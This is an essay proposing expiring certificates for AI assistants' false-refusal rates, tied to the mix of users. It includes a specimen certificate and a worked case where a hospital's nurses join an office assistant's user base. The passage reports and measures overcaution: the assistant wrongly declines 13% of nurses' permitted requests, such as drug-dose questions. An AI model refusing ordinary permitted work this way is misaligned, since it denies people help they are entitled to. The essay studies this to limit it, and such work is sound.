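Developers' safety frameworks rely heavily on capability triggers. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements from methods such as fine-tuning. The February 2026 version added a date trigger, with risk reports every three to six months.

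OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also used capability thresholds, but it covered significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The evaluation group METR bases its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the EU code and includes sections on monitoring after release and on updating model reports. These frameworks don't all depend on capability alone, but they concern severe risks. If a hospital's nurses started using a model, that would not by itself trigger a new assessment under OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy.

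That makes sense for the harms these frameworks were built to prevent, which depend much less on who the ordinary users are.

### How a certificate could expire

None of these rules produces a certificate that lapses when a model's measured rate of false refusals no longer holds for its users. A company could build one from parts that already exist. The first is a description of the test population, listing the kinds of users or requests, their shares, and the false refusal rate and sample size for each. A buyer with a different mix could then reweight the result, and a buyer whose users weren't in the test would know that it didn't apply. Test designers rarely provide this information. Yu and colleagues recommend documenting a benchmark's blind spots and its assumptions about deployment, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed were explicit about what they left out.

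Certifying a model for a fixed term protects against changes that nobody measures, but the right length is hard to choose. The AI Act's four years would be too long for a chatbot like ChatGPT, whose mix of requests changed considerably in a single year. Even a short term doesn't help if a large customer signs up the day after the test, and it makes a company whose users stay the same retest needlessly.

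The certificate could instead lapse when monitoring detects a shift. Many shifts are harmless, so a good trigger is based on which mixes would push the overall rate over a stated limit, as calculated from the conditional rates. Developers could set the range of acceptable mixes in advance, much as manufacturers of AI medical devices do for planned changes to a device.

Staged release provides data on groups that were missing from the test. The developer admits a few members of a new group, grades the model's replies to them, and opens the system to the rest only if the results are acceptable. Companies already give selected customers "private previews" of new models, and Schnurr notes that these can reveal needs that are hard to reproduce in other tests. The legal status of such trials in the EU is uncertain. The AI Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing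 in real-world conditions". It has a special procedure for real-world testing, but only for high-risk systems. The choice of trial users also matters, because a hospital's IT staff may ask very different questions from its night nurses.

Finally, the developer can publish a forecast and check it after release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The certificate would state the expected range, the date of the check, and the grader, which must stay the same until then. A result outside the range would end the certificate whatever the cause, so the check could catch a shift that the monitoring had missed.

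### A specimen certificate

Suppose the company with the office assistant had issued such a certificate in March, when all its customers were software firms. To do so, it would have tested the assistant on 4,000 permitted requests drawn at random from February's traffic and counted how many the assistant wrongly declined.

| Kind of request | Share | Wrongly declined | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
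| Coding | 60% | 12 of 2,400 | 0.5% | 0.3–0.9% |
| Writing and documents | 35% | 14 of 1,400 | 1.0% | 0.6–1.7% |
| Computer security | 5% | 14 of 200 | 7.0% | 4–11% |
| All | 100% | 40 of 4,000 | 1.0% | 0.7–1.4% |

The rest of the certificate sets out its terms.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| System | Office assistant version 4, with the system prompt, tools and filters of March 1 |
| Behavior | False refusal, using version 2 of the grader |
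| Maximum rates | 2% overall and 12% for any listed group |
| Permitted mix | Security questions up to 12% of permitted requests. Requests outside the listed kinds up to 1%, including all those from customers on trial |
| Weekly check | The company sorts 1,000 random requests by kind. The certificate lapses if the mix is outside the permitted range |
| New fields of work | Customers outside software may send up to 0.5% of requests until the company has graded 300 of them |
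| Forecast | The assistant will wrongly decline 0.5–1.5% of 2,000 random requests from July. The company will publish the result by August 10 |
| Term | Ends August 31 |
| Not covered | Fairness, honesty, forbidden requests and deliberate attacks |

The limits on the mix are calculated from the rates. If security questions rose to 12% of traffic and their true rate were 11%, the top of its range, the overall rate would be about 1.9%. The company has no rate for unlisted requests, so it assumes the assistant would decline all of them. If they made up 1% of traffic, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 1% + 1% = 1.99%. If both happened at once, the overall rate could reach almost 3%, so a stricter certificate would limit the two together.

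In mid-June, the hospital group signs up. The software firms send 37,500 permitted requests a week, and the hospital group expects its nurses to send another 12,500, a quarter of the new total. The certificate allows a trial of fewer than 190 requests a week, perhaps enough for one ward. In less than two weeks, the company has graded 300 requests and found that the assistant wrongly declined 39 of them, or 13%. The true rate is probably between 10% and 17%. If all the nurses joined, the overall rate would exceed 3% even at the low end of that range.

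The company therefore can't extend the certificate to the nurses. It could admit some of them and keep the overall rate under 2%, as long as they made up no more than about 8% of traffic. But the model would still decline 13% of those nurses' permitted requests, which exceeds the 12% limit that applies to each group regardless of the overall rate.

Suppose the company then writes new instructions for the hospital's accounts, and the assistant wrongly declines only 12 of the next 300 requests, or 4%. If the nurses made up a quarter of traffic, the overall rate would be 1.75%. That is below the 2% limit, but the nurses' true rate could be as high as 7%, which would make the overall rate 2.5%. To be reasonably sure of staying under the limit, the company would have to grade about 1,800 of the nurses' requests, or limit the nurses to about 17% of traffic for now. The new instructions might also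 make the assistant answer people who are planning an overdose, so the company would need to repeat its tests of forbidden requests on the hospital's accounts.

If the company had ignored the trial rule and admitted all the nurses on July 1, the assistant would have wrongly declined about 1,600 of their requests a week. A certificate with only a fixed term would have stayed in force until August 31, after about 14,000 such refusals. The company would have found the problem much sooner with the weekly check. If half the nurses' requests were about drug doses, about 125 of the 1,000 requests in the first sample would have fallen outside the listed kinds, far above the limit of 10.

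The weekly check would miss the dose questions if the sorting software labeled them as writing. It would also miss a new German software firm that sent only coding requests, even if the assistant wrongly declined 5% of coding requests in German. If that firm sent a third of all requests, the overall rate of wrong refusals would be about 2.3%. The check on July's forecast would probably reveal either problem, because it measures refusals directly, but the company might not publish the result until August 10.

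### Objections to expiring certificates

A certificate like this does little to prevent the gravest harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and one successful request for help with a weapon could matter more than thousands of false refusals. Developers still need stress tests for these rare, grave harms. But false refusals and flattery do most of their damage through repetition, so how often they occur matters too. A developer could report the two kinds of result separately, as the specimen does by excluding deliberate attacks.

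Even for everyday failures, harm depends on severity as well as frequency. The specimen counts a refusal to rewrite an email, which wastes a minute, the same as a refusal to state a maximum dose, which might delay treatment. Only 36 of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A certificate for hospital use would need a separate, lower limit for refusals that could affect a patient.

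Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A company has to examine messages to sort them, and it may need to know users' race or health to check for unequal treatment. Companies can reduce the intrusion by having software assign the labels, as Microsoft does, and by first removing identifying information, as OpenAI did with the conversations it replayed. The specimen classifies requests by kind and customers by industry, so it doesn't require anyone's race or medical history, but it also can't detect unequal treatment by race.

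The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also delayed the EU's high-risk rules, lets providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive personal data to detect and correct serious bias if other data, including artificial or anonymized data, wouldn't work. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. The company must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These safeguards could make a certificate harder to maintain, because an outside auditor might not be allowed to see the data and the company couldn't keep it indefinitely as a baseline. Companies outside the high-risk rules aren't required to make these bias checks.

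Developers also have an incentive to choose a favorable population. A company could test only polite requests from software firms, advertise a 1% false-refusal rate, and mention the population only in a footnote. Or it could define groups so broadly that easy requests conceal hard ones, as the clerks' requests did at the hospital. Requiring companies to state the population doesn't prevent this, but it lets buyers see that they weren't included. A company that wants hospitals to rely on its certificate then has to test hospital requests.

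Independent sampling would help more. An auditor could draw the test requests at random from real traffic, choose some of the groups and publish the worst result among groups above a minimum size. A worst-case bound over the tested population could also show whether a few broad groups masked poor results in a smaller one. For a new product with no traffic, the auditor would have to rely on trials, and the developer might still choose friendly customers to take part. If the developer published how it recruited them, readers could at least judge how representative they were.

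A company doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation for each new group of users, which helps small firms, since they may find constant retesting harder to afford than large ones. In the specimen, the company learned that nurses had a serious problem by grading 300 requests, compared with 4,000 for the original test. European product law follows a similar principle. Schnurr reports that, under the Commission's guidance, manufacturers needn't repeat tests of aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The Digital Omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The chairs who drafted the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so most small firms would never have to write the model reports it requires.

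A small firm could also reuse some of the model developer's results. If the developer published conditional rates for many kinds of request, the firm could reweight those rates to match its own mix of requests, then test only the missing kinds. It would still have to check that its system prompt and filters hadn't changed the rates. In the EU, when a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose the system's known limitations and ways it fails, unless the provider had clearly said that the system was not for such uses.

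Thousands of companies and individuals may run the same open-weight model with different instructions for different users. The developer can't monitor all of these uses, and no single mix of requests represents them, so it makes more sense to certify each deployed system than the model alone. A hospital that installs an open-weight model can record its configuration, sample its staff's requests and set its own limits without sending any messages to the developer.

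The developer can still publish conditional rates for a standard configuration and a result on a public reference population such as WildChat. Outside auditors can use the same conversations, as OpenAI suggests. These results give everyone who installs the model a starting point, but they don't show whether an installer's own users resemble WildChat's. When someone runs the model privately on a laptop, no one else can monitor the requests, so a certificate for that use could practically expire only on a fixed date.
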